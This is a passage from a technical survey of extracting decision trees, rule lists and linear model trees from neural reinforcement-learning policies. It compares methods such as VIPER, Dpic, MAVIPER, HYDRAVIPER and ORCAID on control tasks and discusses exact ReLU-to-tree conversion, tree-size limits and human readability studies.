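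The teacher played Pong from images, but the tree received only quantities that a separate program extracted. The paper calls these inputs a seven-dimensional state but lists eight quantities: the ball's position and velocity in two directions, and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Like the trees built on an image classifier's features, the Pong tree therefore leaves out perception. It does not show how the network finds the ball or whether the network also reacts to something else on the screen.

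### A cost for every action

If a tree is meant to explain a network, collecting data with the tree has a drawback. Some of the states it adds may never occur under the network, yet they help to determine the tests. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, therefore proposed Dpic, which can learn from the teacher's recorded episodes. It also changes what the tree minimises. Every action in every recorded state has an advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and the tree minimises

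Σ [−A(s, T(s)) + α · 1(T(s) ≠ π*(s))]

where T(s) is the tree's action and π*(s) the teacher's. The advantage term charges for the action that the tree takes, so a harmless mistake costs little even if some other action would have been disastrous. In the chain example, "always left" costs 30 on the teacher's recorded path and "always right" costs nothing, so Dpic without the penalty would choose correctly between the two.

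The penalty α (unrelated to the α in the chain) is there because the sum runs over states that the teacher visits, while the tree's return depends on states that the tree visits. The two sets are similar only if the tree behaves like the teacher. A small tree may behave differently, and the penalty makes it match the teacher more closely.

Costs also need a different rule for choosing splits. Suppose that taking the action "left" in every state of a node costs 10 in total, and taking "right" costs 20. A split divides the states into two groups. Left costs 5 and right costs 8 in one group, and left costs 5 and right costs 12 in the other. Left is still cheaper in both groups, so the total cost stays at 10, as it does for any split that leaves left the cheaper action on both sides. If every candidate split is like this, choosing by total cost is arbitrary. Dpic instead measures the entropy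 of the cost shares, which falls slightly here, from 0.918 to 0.912 bits, so it can prefer a split that starts to separate the costs before any action changes.

Li and colleagues tried trees of six sizes, from 1 to 63 nodes, on cart-pole, mountain car and Acrobot, where the controller has to swing up a two-part arm. A version of Dpic had the highest return in 15 of the 18 combinations of task and tree size. But they compared four versions of Dpic with three other methods and chose α based on the returns, and some of the gaps were tiny, such as −82.0 against −82.4 on Acrobot. The version of VIPER they tested also learned only from the teacher's episodes.

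The Pong experiment gives better evidence for the original purpose of explaining the network. With tree size limited to 80, Dpic scored about as well as the full VIPER but visited states more like the teacher's. The distance between the tree's and the teacher's state distributions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.087 for Dpic and 0.345 for VIPER. Without the student's own states, VIPER scored −7.6, compared with 21.0 for the full version. So a tree trained only on the teacher's states can play well if the costs used in training are detailed enough, and Dpic's closer match to the teacher is a reason to prefer it as an explanation.

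### Several agents with one tree each

Extraction is harder when several agents act together. Each tree has to work alongside other trees, which make mistakes that the original networks did not. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, compared two ways of adapting VIPER. IVIPER extracts one tree at a time, while networks continue to control all the other agents. MAVIPER lets all the trees act together while it collects data, and changes two more things:

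- The weight of a state compares an agent's teacher action with its worst action, averaged over what the other agents might do.
- The trees grow in turn, one level at a time. Before choosing a test, the algorithm predicts whether the other agents' finished trees will act correctly in each state, and drops the states in which too few of them will.

The second change keeps a tree from spending tests on states where its own correct action would be wasted because its teammates fail.

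Milani and colleagues limited the trees to a depth of 6 and tested them in simple simulated worlds. When one agent used a tree and the others used networks, both IVIPER and MAVIPER kept at least 75% of the teacher's performance in most settings. The methods differed when whole teams used trees. In one game, two defenders have to cover two targets so that an adversary cannot tell which is the real one. Against a range of opponents, IVIPER's defenders succeeded 33% of the time and MAVIPER's 77%. Each MAVIPER defender's tree mostly used the position of a different target, while both IVIPER defenders' trees relied on the position of the real one, which may explain the gap. In a predator-and-prey game, MAVIPER's advantage was mostly not statistically significant.

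MAVIPER's joint training is slow. HYDRAVIPER, from *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025), instead coordinates a team's trees through the weights on the training states. It averages the team's Q-functions and weights each state by the gap in value between the team's best and worst joint actions. All the trees in a team then learn separately from the same resampled data. The method also saves simulation time by collecting more episodes late in training and testing promising trees more often than poor ones. The table gives results for trees of depth 4, with running times in minutes. The traffic tasks simulate real roads with three and seven sets of signals.

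| Task and measure | Networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering three targets, penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 (41 min) | 144.4 (353 min) | 144.5 (3 min) |
| Defending two targets, reward (higher is better) | 8.19 | 6.94 (34 min) | 7.74 (196 min) | 7.72 (20 min) |
| Traffic in Cologne, queue length | 18.9 | 22.1 (564 min) | 25.9 (625 min) | 16.7 (228 min) |
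| Traffic in Ingolstadt, queue length | 23.0 | 21.5 (1,262 min) | 24.3 (872 min) | 19.8 (187 min) |

HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER on the simple games in much less time. On traffic control, MAVIPER produced the longest queues of any method, so growing trees jointly does not help on every task. HYDRAVIPER's trees produced shorter queues than the networks they copied, although the difference was clear only in Ingolstadt and was within the margin of error in Cologne.

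Finding a team's worst joint action means trying every combination of the agents' actions, and each added agent multiplies the number of combinations. The seven Ingolstadt traffic signals have 1,944 combinations. Chen and colleagues split the signals into two groups of neighbouring junctions, the larger of which had 72 combinations. This reduced the running time by 20% without harming performance.

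### Harder tasks and newer methods

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of extraction so far in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They produced about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks, with three methods: copying recorded actions, DAgger, and DAgger with VIPER's weights. On classic control problems such as cart-pole, the students almost always matched their teachers, and DAgger was more efficient than copying recorded actions, as the theory for weak students predicts.

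Atari games were harder, even though the students received lists of objects rather than pixels. The weighted version of DAgger did best on these games, but the average student fell well short of its teacher. Trees tended to do better here than the other kinds of student. Some small policies solved Pong, which has 20 input variables in this version, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. Kohler and colleagues tried trees of at most 128 nodes, whereas VIPER's perfect Pong tree had 769, so Seaquest may need a larger tree.

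VIPER now often serves as the baseline for new methods. *DiPRL* (2026) compares it with PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural policies, which also supplied VIPER's teacher:

| Task | PPO network | VIPER tree |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 283.11 | 164.33 |
| DoorKey (find a key, open a door) | 0.97 | 0.55 |

The tree matched the network on cart-pole. On lunar lander, its return stayed below 200, the level at which Kohler and colleagues count the task as solved. Part of the gap may come from the weights, because PPO does not learn a Q-function. *DiPRL* avoids extraction by training a soft program with reinforcement learning while pushing it towards yes-or-no choices, so that little changes when it becomes discrete. This program scored 0.95 on DoorKey.

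Other methods also learn from a teacher policy but give the student a richer form. MoËT trains several trees for different regions of the state space and combines them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that MoËT beats VIPER on fidelity and return, but Milani and colleagues judged the gain too small to justify a policy that is harder to read. For games with many variables and actions, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) presents separate trees for agents trained with three algorithms on Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner.

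Adding only a few oblique tests takes less computation. The neural Pong policy in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has slanted decision boundaries. The paper's method, INTERPRETER, therefore also tests the difference between two variables, such as the height of the ball minus the height of the paddle. Twenty variables give only 190 pairs, so CART can still try them all, and a person can still read the result. INTERPRETER then prunes the tree and prints it as a Python program that a user can edit.

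## Policies with continuous actions: oblique splits and linear leaves

Many controllers output a continuous value, such as a torque or a steering angle, instead of choosing between a few actions. CART can copy them with a regression tree, in which each leaf stores the controller's average command over the training states that reach it. Such a tree copies smoothly varying commands poorly because each leaf outputs a constant, and it also struggles with slanted boundaries because its splits are axis-aligned.

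### Fixed levels and staircases

Suppose a network's torque rises in a straight line from −3 to 3 as one input rises, and all values of the input are equally common. A tree with L constant leaves of equal width can output only L different torques, an effect called quantisation. The tree's largest error is 3/L and its R² is 1 − 1/L², so ten leaves give an R² of 0.99. If the torque depends linearly and equally on two inputs, reaching the same R² requires a 10 by 10 grid of leaves, and with four inputs it requires 10,000 leaves. A single linear leaf reproduces the torque exactly in all three cases.

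*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* shows this effect on the inverted pendulum, a version of cart-pole with a continuous force between −3 and 3. The student is a tree of depth 7, so it can output at most 128 different forces. Its outputs form horizontal bands when plotted against the network's force. The tree kept the pole up for 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, but its jumps in force made the pole oscillate.

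Slanted boundaries cause a separate error. Take two inputs between 0 and 1, and a network that responds in one way where x₁ < x₂ and in another where x₁ > x₂. An axis-aligned tree can cut this square into k columns of equal width and put one threshold on x₂ in each column, which takes 2k leaves. The best threshold is the height at which the diagonal crosses the middle of the column. It leaves two misclassified triangles per column, each with an area of 1/(8k²), so the total misclassified area is

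k · 2 · 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

An error of 1% therefore requires 25 columns, or 50 leaves, and an error of 0.1% requires 500 leaves. The oblique test x₁ < x₂ makes no errors with two leaves. The staircase needs more leaves when the boundary depends on more variables. For the boundary x₃ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 in a cube, an error of 1% requires 17 by 17 columns, or 578 leaves.

One way to avoid the staircase is to give the tree a combination of variables as an extra input. The pendulum tree received "pole urgency", the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity. An axis-aligned test on this input is a slanted test on the two original variables. This works only if someone knows in advance which combination matters, whereas an oblique tree learns its combinations from the data.

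*Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws using Oblique Decision Trees* (2025) applies trees with oblique splits and linear leaves to model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. For a linear system with linear constraints and a quadratic cost, the control law is piecewise linear with flat boundaries, so such a tree can match it exactly, as it can match a ReLU network.

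Linear leaves probably matter more than oblique splits when actions are continuous. Suppose a network outputs a force of 0.5θ + 0.4ω, limited to the range −3 to 3. A tree with two oblique splits and three leaves can reproduce this exactly. An axis-aligned tree with linear leaves sends some states near where the force reaches a limit to the wrong leaf, but the error is small because the neighboring leaves' formulas give almost the same force there. With discrete actions, every state sent to the wrong leaf gets the wrong action.

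*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) trained oblique trees by reinforcement learning without a teacher, and its results fit this reasoning. On tasks with continuous actions, all tree types with linear leaves earned high rewards and differed less from one another than trees did on discrete tasks. The paper's own trees outperformed neural networks by about 2% on continuous lunar lander and 3% on a two-legged walker.

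### Half-cheetah with constant leaves

Half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner with 17 inputs and six joint torques as outputs. In their 2018 paper on VIPER, Bastani and colleagues extracted a regression tree with 9,757 nodes from a network trained to make it run. The tree's return was 4,014, or 96% of the network's 4,189.

Constant leaves can therefore work on a fairly hard task, but a binary tree of this size has 4,879 leaves with six torques each. That is still too few leaves to cover the state space evenly, because splitting each of the 17 inputs once would produce 131,072 boxes. So the tree can be detailed only in the few regions that the runner visits.

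*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* limited its trees to 1,024 leaves. Before any pruning, they had these returns on tasks with continuous actions:

| Task | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Mountain car | 94 | 94 |
| Lunar lander | 236 | 262 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged walker) | 1,815 | 3,917 |

On half-cheetah the tree kept only 56% of the teacher network's return, probably because of the limit on leaves, according to the paper. The teacher was also much better than VIPER's. The tree was smaller than VIPER's but had a higher absolute return, so a lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean a worse controller.

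Bastani and colleagues also tried linear leaves on cart-pole with a continuous force. A tree with one axis-aligned test and two linear leaves reached the maximum return of 200. This was an easy case because the tree's teacher was a classical controller whose commands are close to linear near the upright position.

### A ship that docks itself

A linear model tree has axis-aligned splits and linear leaves. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) uses one to explain a network that docks a ship in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The network reads nine inputs, including the ship's position relative to the berth, its velocity and the nearest obstacle. It sets the force and angle of two rotating thrusters at the stern and the force of a third thruster at the bow.

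The algorithm grows the tree much as CART does, but fits a linear regression on each side of every candidate split and scores the split by the remaining error. It expands the leaf where a split reduces the error most, with a little randomness so that repeated runs produce different trees. The tree could therefore grow to depth 15 where the network's behaviour was complicated and stop at depth 5 elsewhere. The researchers also let each tree steer the ship, and added training data from the episodes that ended in a collision.

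The finished tree had 681 leaves. Each leaf has nine weights and a constant for each of the five commands, so the tree has about 34,000 leaf parameters, compared with about 166,000 in the network. The tree's average error was between 7.6% and 9.3% of each command's range. When it steered the ship, it hit an obstacle about 3% more often than the network did.

Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, improved the tree by restricting the search. The new algorithm looks first for splits on the ship's position and heading relative to the berth, then on the nearest obstacle, and finally on velocity. They compared the results with a tree from the unrestricted search:

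| Search | Leaves | Average error, as a share of each command's range |
|---|---|---|
| Any input at any node | 467 | 3.8% to 7.8% |
| Inputs in a fixed order | 100 | 1.8% to 2.7% |
| Inputs in a fixed order | 312 | 1.3% to 2.2% |

A tree with fewer than a quarter as many leaves was more accurate on every command, so the earlier trees were large partly because of the greedy search. The researchers left out oblique splits because they are harder to read and take much longer to find. Even the best tree steered less well than the network.

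Linear leaves remove the steps within each leaf, but the output can still jump between leaves because the regressions on the two sides of a split don't have to agree at the boundary. The ship's commands sometimes changed abruptly when its state crossed a boundary. Comparing the tree and the network one command at a time can also mislead, because a thruster's angle makes no difference when its force is zero, and small errors in several commands can add up to a very different total force. Gjærum and colleagues therefore also compared the total forces and turning moments that the tree and the network would apply to the ship.

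In normal use the network steers and the tree runs beside it to provide explanations. The importance of input i is its share of the active leaf's formula:

I_i = w_i x_i / Σ |w_j x_j|

Suppose a leaf sets a thruster's force to 0.6 × distance − 2 × speed + 5, the distance is 30 and the speed is 4. Distance contributes 18 and speed −8, so their importances are 69% and −31%. This calculation ignores the tests that led to the leaf, and a leaf with only a constant has no importances. The explanation also describes the tree's command, which may differ from the network's. The two commands differed most in episodes where the network failed, and Gjærum and colleagues suggest alerting a human supervisor when the difference is large.

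### How ORCAID builds its rules

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) combines oblique splits with linear leaves, then simplifies the tree into a short list of rules. It first runs the network and records the states visited, scaling each continuous input to between 0 and 1. Because some regions, such as the area around the starting state, appear far more often than others, ORCAID groups the states into clusters and picks cluster centres at random with equal probability. It then adds a little noise to each chosen centre and runs the network at the new point to get its action. For a simple pendulum, 20,000 recorded steps were grouped into 15 clusters, which were used to generate 5,000 training points. Half-cheetah needed 6,000 clusters and 40,000 points.

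ORCAID searches for each oblique split in three stages:

1. It reduces the inputs to a smaller number d of combinations that capture most of their variation (principal component analysis) and rescales them.
2. It picks d training points at random and computes the hyperplane through them, which is a line if d is 2. The points (0.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25), for example, give the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.75. It repeats this many times in parallel, fits linear regressions on both sides of each hyperplane and keeps the one with the smallest remaining error.
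3. If that error is still too large, it improves the hyperplane by differential evolution, which creates new candidates by combining existing ones and keeps the better ones.

CART splits where the average command changes, while this search splits where the slope of the command changes, so it needs no splits along a long, steady slope. Each leaf has one linear formula per action. ORCAID drops an input from a formula if the input's weight is tiny or if removing it barely increases the error.

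ORCAID next fits a single formula to two neighbouring leaves and merges them if the error stays below a limit, or if it rises by less than 5% in each leaf. A merged region can have an irregular shape, so its description may combine several tests with "and", "or" and "not". Standard methods for simplifying logical formulas then shorten the description.

These steps run inside a DAgger loop that adds to the training data only the states where the rules' action differs widely from the network's. The loop stops when no such states remain or when the return falls.

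For mountain car, one run produced just two rules, where x is the scaled position and v the scaled velocity:

- If any of three oblique tests holds, push with force 0.8x + 0.4.
- Otherwise, push with force 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

With inputs between 0 and 1, the first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so the tests determine whether the push is to the right or left, and the formulas its strength. These two rules performed as well as the network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count 16 parameters in them, compared with an average of 24 over nine runs.

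### Results on nine control tasks

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues trained three networks for each of nine tasks and fitted three surrogates of each type to every network. They compared ORCAID with three baselines and gave each of them a DAgger loop too:

- CART has axis-aligned splits and constant leaves.
- Cubist learns rules with axis-aligned conditions and a linear formula in each rule.
- RuleFit uses one linear formula for the whole state space, with rules as extra on/off inputs.

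Each cell in the table gives the return as a percentage of the network's, the mean squared error on test data in thousandths, and the model size.

| Task | ORCAID | CART | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 98% / 17 / 24 | 99% / 20 / 185 | 97% / 22 / 49 | 82% / 36 / 61 |
| Pendulum | 92% / 24 / 59 | 93% / 37 / 1,625 | 95% / 21 / 250 | 60% / 104 / 43 |
| Lunar lander | 90% / 71 / 316 | 39% / 102 / 4,099 | 88% / 64 / 1,161 | 79% / 100 / 137 |
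| Inverted pendulum | 84% / 15 / 19 | 85% / 7 / 848 | 82% / 8 / 27 | 78% / 13 / 61 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103% / 12 / 146 | 5% / 42 / 4,147 | 69% / 12 / 1,595 | 7% / 43 / 94 |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 80% / 3 / 457 | 56% / 7 / 3,328 | 81% / 2 / 4,820 | 42% / 8 / 212 |
| Swimmer | 90% / 59 / 62 | 95% / 58 / 2,384 | 101% / 36 / 2,761 | 87% / 65 / 109 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 89% / 51 / 720 | 17% / 56 / 4,238 | 86% / 46 / 850 | 85% / 77 / 287 |
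| Half-cheetah | 78% / 51 / 3,215 | 47% / 72 / 6,032 | 85% / 42 / 7,500 | 46% / 81 / 721 |

Cubist differs from CART mainly in its linear formulas, and it did far better on lunar lander, the double pendulum, reacher, hopper and half-cheetah. ORCAID adds oblique splits. Its models were smaller than Cubist's on every task, but its returns were mostly close to Cubist's and clearly higher only on the double pendulum. So the linear formulas account for most of the gain in return, and oblique splits mainly reduce model size.

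Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also removed parts of ORCAID one at a time. With constant leaves, its return on the pendulum at depth 3 fell from 92% to 78%. Without merging, the model at depth 4 grew from 92 to 130 parameters and performed no better. Removing the DAgger loop made no difference on the pendulum but lowered the return on swimmer from 90% to 72%.

The reported sizes overstate how large the CART trees are. ORCAID's size is the count of numbers in its tests and formulas, plus the conditions that define each region. CART's size is the sum, over all leaves, of the number of inputs plus the leaf's depth. A full tree of depth 3 for mountain car therefore has a size of 8 × (2 + 3) = 40, although it can be stored with 22 numbers (a variable and a threshold for each of seven tests, and eight constants).

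The distortion is larger on half-cheetah, where a size of 6,032 corresponds to fewer than 250 leaves. Such a tree can be stored as about 2,000 numbers, fewer than the ORCAID model needs. It also has far fewer leaves than VIPER's tree, which has 4,879 and kept 96% of a different network's return. Trees with constant leaves can therefore do better on this task than the 47% in the table.

Half-cheetah was also ORCAID's weakest result. Its return was lower than Cubist's, although the difference was not statistically significant. A model with 3,215 parameters is also too large to read as a whole. Training took about 30 minutes, compared with 15 seconds for CART.

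### Lower error, lower return

As with discrete actions, a closer match to the network does not guarantee a higher return. On hopper, CART had a smaller error than RuleFit (56 against 77) but kept only 17% of the network's return, while RuleFit kept 85%. On the double pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist had the same error, but ORCAID reached 103% of the network's return and Cubist 69%.

The clearest case is Cubist on the inverted pendulum. With one rule, a single linear formula with four weights, its error was 17 and its return was 101%. With up to four rules, its error fell to 8, but its return also fell, to 82%. The table shows the larger model because Lopez-Miguel and colleagues chose model sizes by test error. They attribute such results to errors that accumulate over an episode. Jumps between formulas may also contribute, since a single formula has none, but the experiment did not test this.

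A surrogate can help improve the network it imitates. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took rules from the surrogates, mirrored their conditions along one or more inputs, and let the mirrored rules override the network wherever they applied. On swimmer, mirrored ORCAID rules raised the return for all nine surrogates, by up to 2.5%, which suggests the networks had not fully learned the symmetry of the swimmer's body. Rules from CART trees produced gains of a similar size, so the method does not depend on oblique splits.

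### Who judged the rules readable

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models instead of people to judge how easy the rules are to understand. The models scored each surrogate from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, without being given its returns. ORCAID averaged 4.3 on mountain car, compared with 2.1 for CART, and all six models preferred ORCAID on seven of the nine tasks. They split evenly on hopper and half-cheetah, where CART had the higher average score.

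Several of the questions ask whether a model has too many regions or parameters, so the scores partly measure size again. The language models also read the CART trees as printed text, which ran to more than 200 lines for the pendulum, while the ORCAID model had three tests and four formulas. An engineer may or may not find a long list of simple thresholds easier to check than a few weighted sums of scaled inputs. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave that comparison to a future study with human participants.

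## Tree size: what exact agreement needs and what a person can read

A larger surrogate tree can usually match its network more closely. For a ReLU network, some finite tree with oblique splits gives the same output as the network on every input, but that tree is usually far too large to read.

### From on/off patterns to tests

A ReLU unit is on when its weighted sum is positive, and a ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs where the same units are on. A network with h hidden units has at most 2^h on/off patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

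A tree can find the right region by testing the units one at a time. The test for a unit in the first hidden layer checks whether the unit's weighted sum is positive, which is an oblique split. A second-layer unit's sum depends on which first-layer units are on, but the earlier tests on the path determine that, so this sum is also linear in the original inputs. After the last hidden unit, the leaf stores the network's linear formula for the region. If the network picks the action with the highest score, a few more oblique tests compare the scores. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves this equivalence for networks with a single output unit.

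Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

It gives action A the score h₁ − h₂ and action B a constant score of 1, and it picks A if A's score is higher. There are four patterns:

| h₁ | h₂ | Score of A | The network picks A when |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | never |
| off | on | x₂ − x₁, which is negative here | never |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ > 1 |
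| on | on | (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ | x₂ > 0.5 |

The full tree tests x₁ + x₂ > 0 at the root, tests x₁ − x₂ > 0 on both branches, and then compares the scores in each of the four regions, which takes seven tests and eight leaves. In the first two rows, where h₁ is off, B always wins, so removing those two comparisons leaves five tests and six leaves. Both leaves with h₁ off then return B, and merging them leaves four tests and five leaves. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the network computes h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, so A wins with a score of 2. The same input satisfies the tree's tests x₁ + x₂ > 0, x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₂ > 0.5, so the tree also returns A.

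An even smaller tree, with two tests and three leaves, gives the same answers, because the network picks A exactly when x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₂ > 0.5. The conversion produces a larger tree because it tests every hidden unit, including units that switch on or off where the action doesn't change.

### Removing branches that no input can reach

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, automated this conversion for controllers with discrete actions. They call the results soft decision trees, but each test gives a yes-or-no answer, so the trees behave like ordinary oblique ones. The algorithm starts at the root and handles each node as follows:

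1. If some hidden unit is on for some of the inputs that reach the node and off for others, it splits on the earliest such unit.
2. If no such unit remains but more than one action can still win, it splits on the difference between two actions' scores.
3. If only one action can win, it makes a leaf with that action.

The tests on a path are linear inequalities, so a linear program can determine whether any input satisfies all of them. If none does, the algorithm never creates the branch.

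This saves a great deal when the controller has few inputs. A layer of 32 units has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, on/off patterns. With two inputs, however, the 32 units correspond to 32 lines in a plane, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 pieces. In general, N units and n inputs give at most

Σ C(N, k), for k from 0 to n

pieces, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of N. Chang and colleagues multiply this number over the hidden layers, and then by 2 to the power of the number of actions, to get an upper limit on the number of nodes. For two hidden layers of 32 units, the limit is about 2.2 million nodes on mountain car, which has two inputs and three actions. On cart-pole, with four inputs and two actions, it is about 6.9 billion.

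For a fixed number of inputs and layers, this limit is polynomial in the width of the layers, but the exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers, so it rises quickly. If a layer has no more units than the network has inputs, the sum equals 2^N and the limit gives no reduction. This is usually the case for images. With 784 pixels and a layer of 100 units, for example, the limit is 2^100 pieces. The controllers in the experiments were small, and the algorithm converted each one in less than a minute.

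Chang and colleagues then tested whether the trees were easier to verify. On mountain car, they used a solver to try to prove that the car reaches the hilltop within a given number of steps from any starting position in a short interval. Their first method puts all the steps into one formula, with a copy of the controller for each step. Even for a network with a single hidden unit, the solver needed more than 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps, compared with beyond 64 steps for the equivalent three-leaf tree. On cart-pole, the solver failed for every controller beyond 10 steps.

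Their second method takes one or two steps at a time and encloses all the reachable states in a box before continuing. It verified the trees up to 21 times faster than the networks on mountain car over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast on cart-pole over 25 steps. The advantage grew with the number of layers. The researchers used their own solver for both trees and networks and left a fuller comparison with leading verification tools to future work, so the trees' advantage over a specialised network verifier could be smaller.

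Unlike an approximate surrogate, an exact tree agrees with the network everywhere, so any proof about the tree's behavior also holds for the network. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the network in control of the system and using the tree only for verification.

### Exact trees that explain nothing

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extended the equivalence to convolutional networks and presented the tree form as a source of interpretability. The tree computes the same function as the network, but that does not make the tree readable. For a digit classifier with 784 input pixels and one hidden layer of 100 units, a path through the equivalent tree can contain 100 tests with 784 weights each, or 78,400 weights in total. These are all the weights of the hidden layer, so reading the path means reading most of the network. Even the 6,272 weights on a path through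 Frosst and Hinton's soft tree were too many to check by eye.

Writing out the tree also loses the network's compactness. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) showed that M neurons are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share parameters, so ten neurons can represent a tree with 1,024 leaves.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, an algorithm that limits the tree's size by building only the branches that training examples reach. The tree can have no more leaves than there are training examples, but it needs a new branch whenever an input produces a new on/off pattern. The method covers convolutional and recurrent networks. For a recurrent network, the tree tests every unit again at each time step.

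Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting trees may be too complex to understand and that the method may not scale to image tasks. They therefore use the exact tree's linear formulas to calculate how much each input contributes to the output, for a single decision or averaged over a data set. The user sees a list of these input importances instead of the tree.

### Functions that have no small tree

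In the two-input example, a much smaller tree gave the same answers as the converted one, but some functions have no small equivalent tree. One example is the parity of n bits, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tree tests one bit at a time. If one of its paths never tests a particular bit, two inputs that follow that path and differ only in that bit get the same answer, although their parities differ. Every path must therefore test all n bits, so the tree needs 2^n leaves. For 20 bits, that is 1,048,576 leaves, yet a ReLU network with a single layer of 20 hidden units can compute the same function.

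Allowing some errors hardly helps. If the path to a leaf leaves even one bit untested, the leaf is right on exactly half of the inputs that reach it, because those inputs pair off with opposite parities. A tree with 1,000 leaves can therefore agree with the 20-bit parity network on at most 50.05% of inputs.

Oblique splits avoid this problem for parity. Parity depends only on how many bits are 1, so a tree can test the sum of the bits against thresholds. The sum of 20 bits has 21 possible values, so a tree of depth 5 with 21 leaves is enough. The size of the tree a function needs can therefore depend heavily on the kind of test used. The staircase approximation of a slanted boundary, described in the previous section, is a milder example of this effect.

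### Finding a small tree inside a network

Even when a small tree exists, the usual methods may not find it. Suppose a network's output is the parity of two of its 50 input bits. A tree with four leaves copies it exactly, but no single test at the root lowers the Gini impurity, so CART can't distinguish the two relevant bits from the other 48 when it chooses the first split.

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, shows how the network's internal activations can guide the search. Let φ(x) be the list of activations for input x. The central assumption, the linear representation property, concerns every path from the root of the hidden tree to any of its nodes. For each such path there must be a list of weights w, of length (norm) at most τ, such that

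w · φ(x) = 1 if x passes all the tests on the path, and 0 otherwise.

For example, if the path requires bits 3 and 8 to be 1, some weighted sum of the activations must equal 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can therefore check a partial path before it has the rest of the tree, because a path without such a sum cannot belong to the tree.

Under this assumption, and for inputs of d random bits, Boix-Adserà's algorithm finds an explicit tree of the same size s as the hidden one. Its running time is polynomial in the number of activations, their largest norm, d, s and τ. For other input distributions, the time depends on 2^r instead of s, where r is the depth of the tree, so the method is fast only for shallow trees.

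The best earlier method for random bits used only the network's outputs and took about d² · s^O(log log s) time, which is only slightly worse than polynomial because log log s grows extremely slowly. The idea of searching the activations is probably the more useful part of the result, and Boix-Adserà also considers it the more significant contribution.

The theorem applies only if the network computes a small tree and represents each of the tree's intermediate steps linearly. The experiments that recovered trees used networks trained to imitate a decision tree, which makes both conditions likely. They don't show that a network trained to recognise photographs or control a robot would meet these conditions, and Boix-Adserà points out that many networks learn functions that no small tree can compute.

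According to a separate theorem, if some candidate tree matches the network exactly, about log(1/δ)/ε random inputs are enough to find, with probability 1 − δ, a tree that disagrees with the network on at most a share ε of inputs. For 1% disagreement and 95% confidence, this is 300 inputs, times some constant. The number doesn't depend on how many candidate trees there are, but the theorem doesn't include a fast way to search through them.

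### What people can follow

A verification program can work through a tree with 1,800 tests, but a person can't. Few studies have measured what people can follow. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three controllers for cart-pole: a hardened tree, a hardened rule list and a network. For each controller, participants worked out which way it would push in five states, then rated how understandable and usable it was. They rated the tree and the rule list clearly higher than the network and finished the task faster with them.

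Silva and colleagues gave participants a simplified network, with no activation functions and only binary weights, instead of a real controller, to spare them difficult arithmetic. When shown the full network after the study, participants consistently said they would have given up if they had had to use it. The true gap between trees and networks is therefore probably larger than the study found. However, the study measured ratings and completion times, not how often people predicted the push correctly, and it tested only small policies for one simple task.

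A later study compared policies for Pong, including the tree programs from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Participants judged how well they could tell which inputs mattered, how the policy chose an action, and whether it chose correctly for the right reasons. The tree programs did best on all three. These judgments are again opinions, and people can feel that they understand a policy when they don't. Mutahar and Miller's study of bird classifiers is better evidence, because the researchers counted how often participants correctly predicted the network's output.

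None of these studies varied tree size to find the point at which people can no longer follow the tree. The two limits given here are conventions: Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 internal nodes, and in the work on dtControl2+ε, a tool discussed below, a tree counts as explainable if it has at most 15 nodes in total.

### Measuring readability without people

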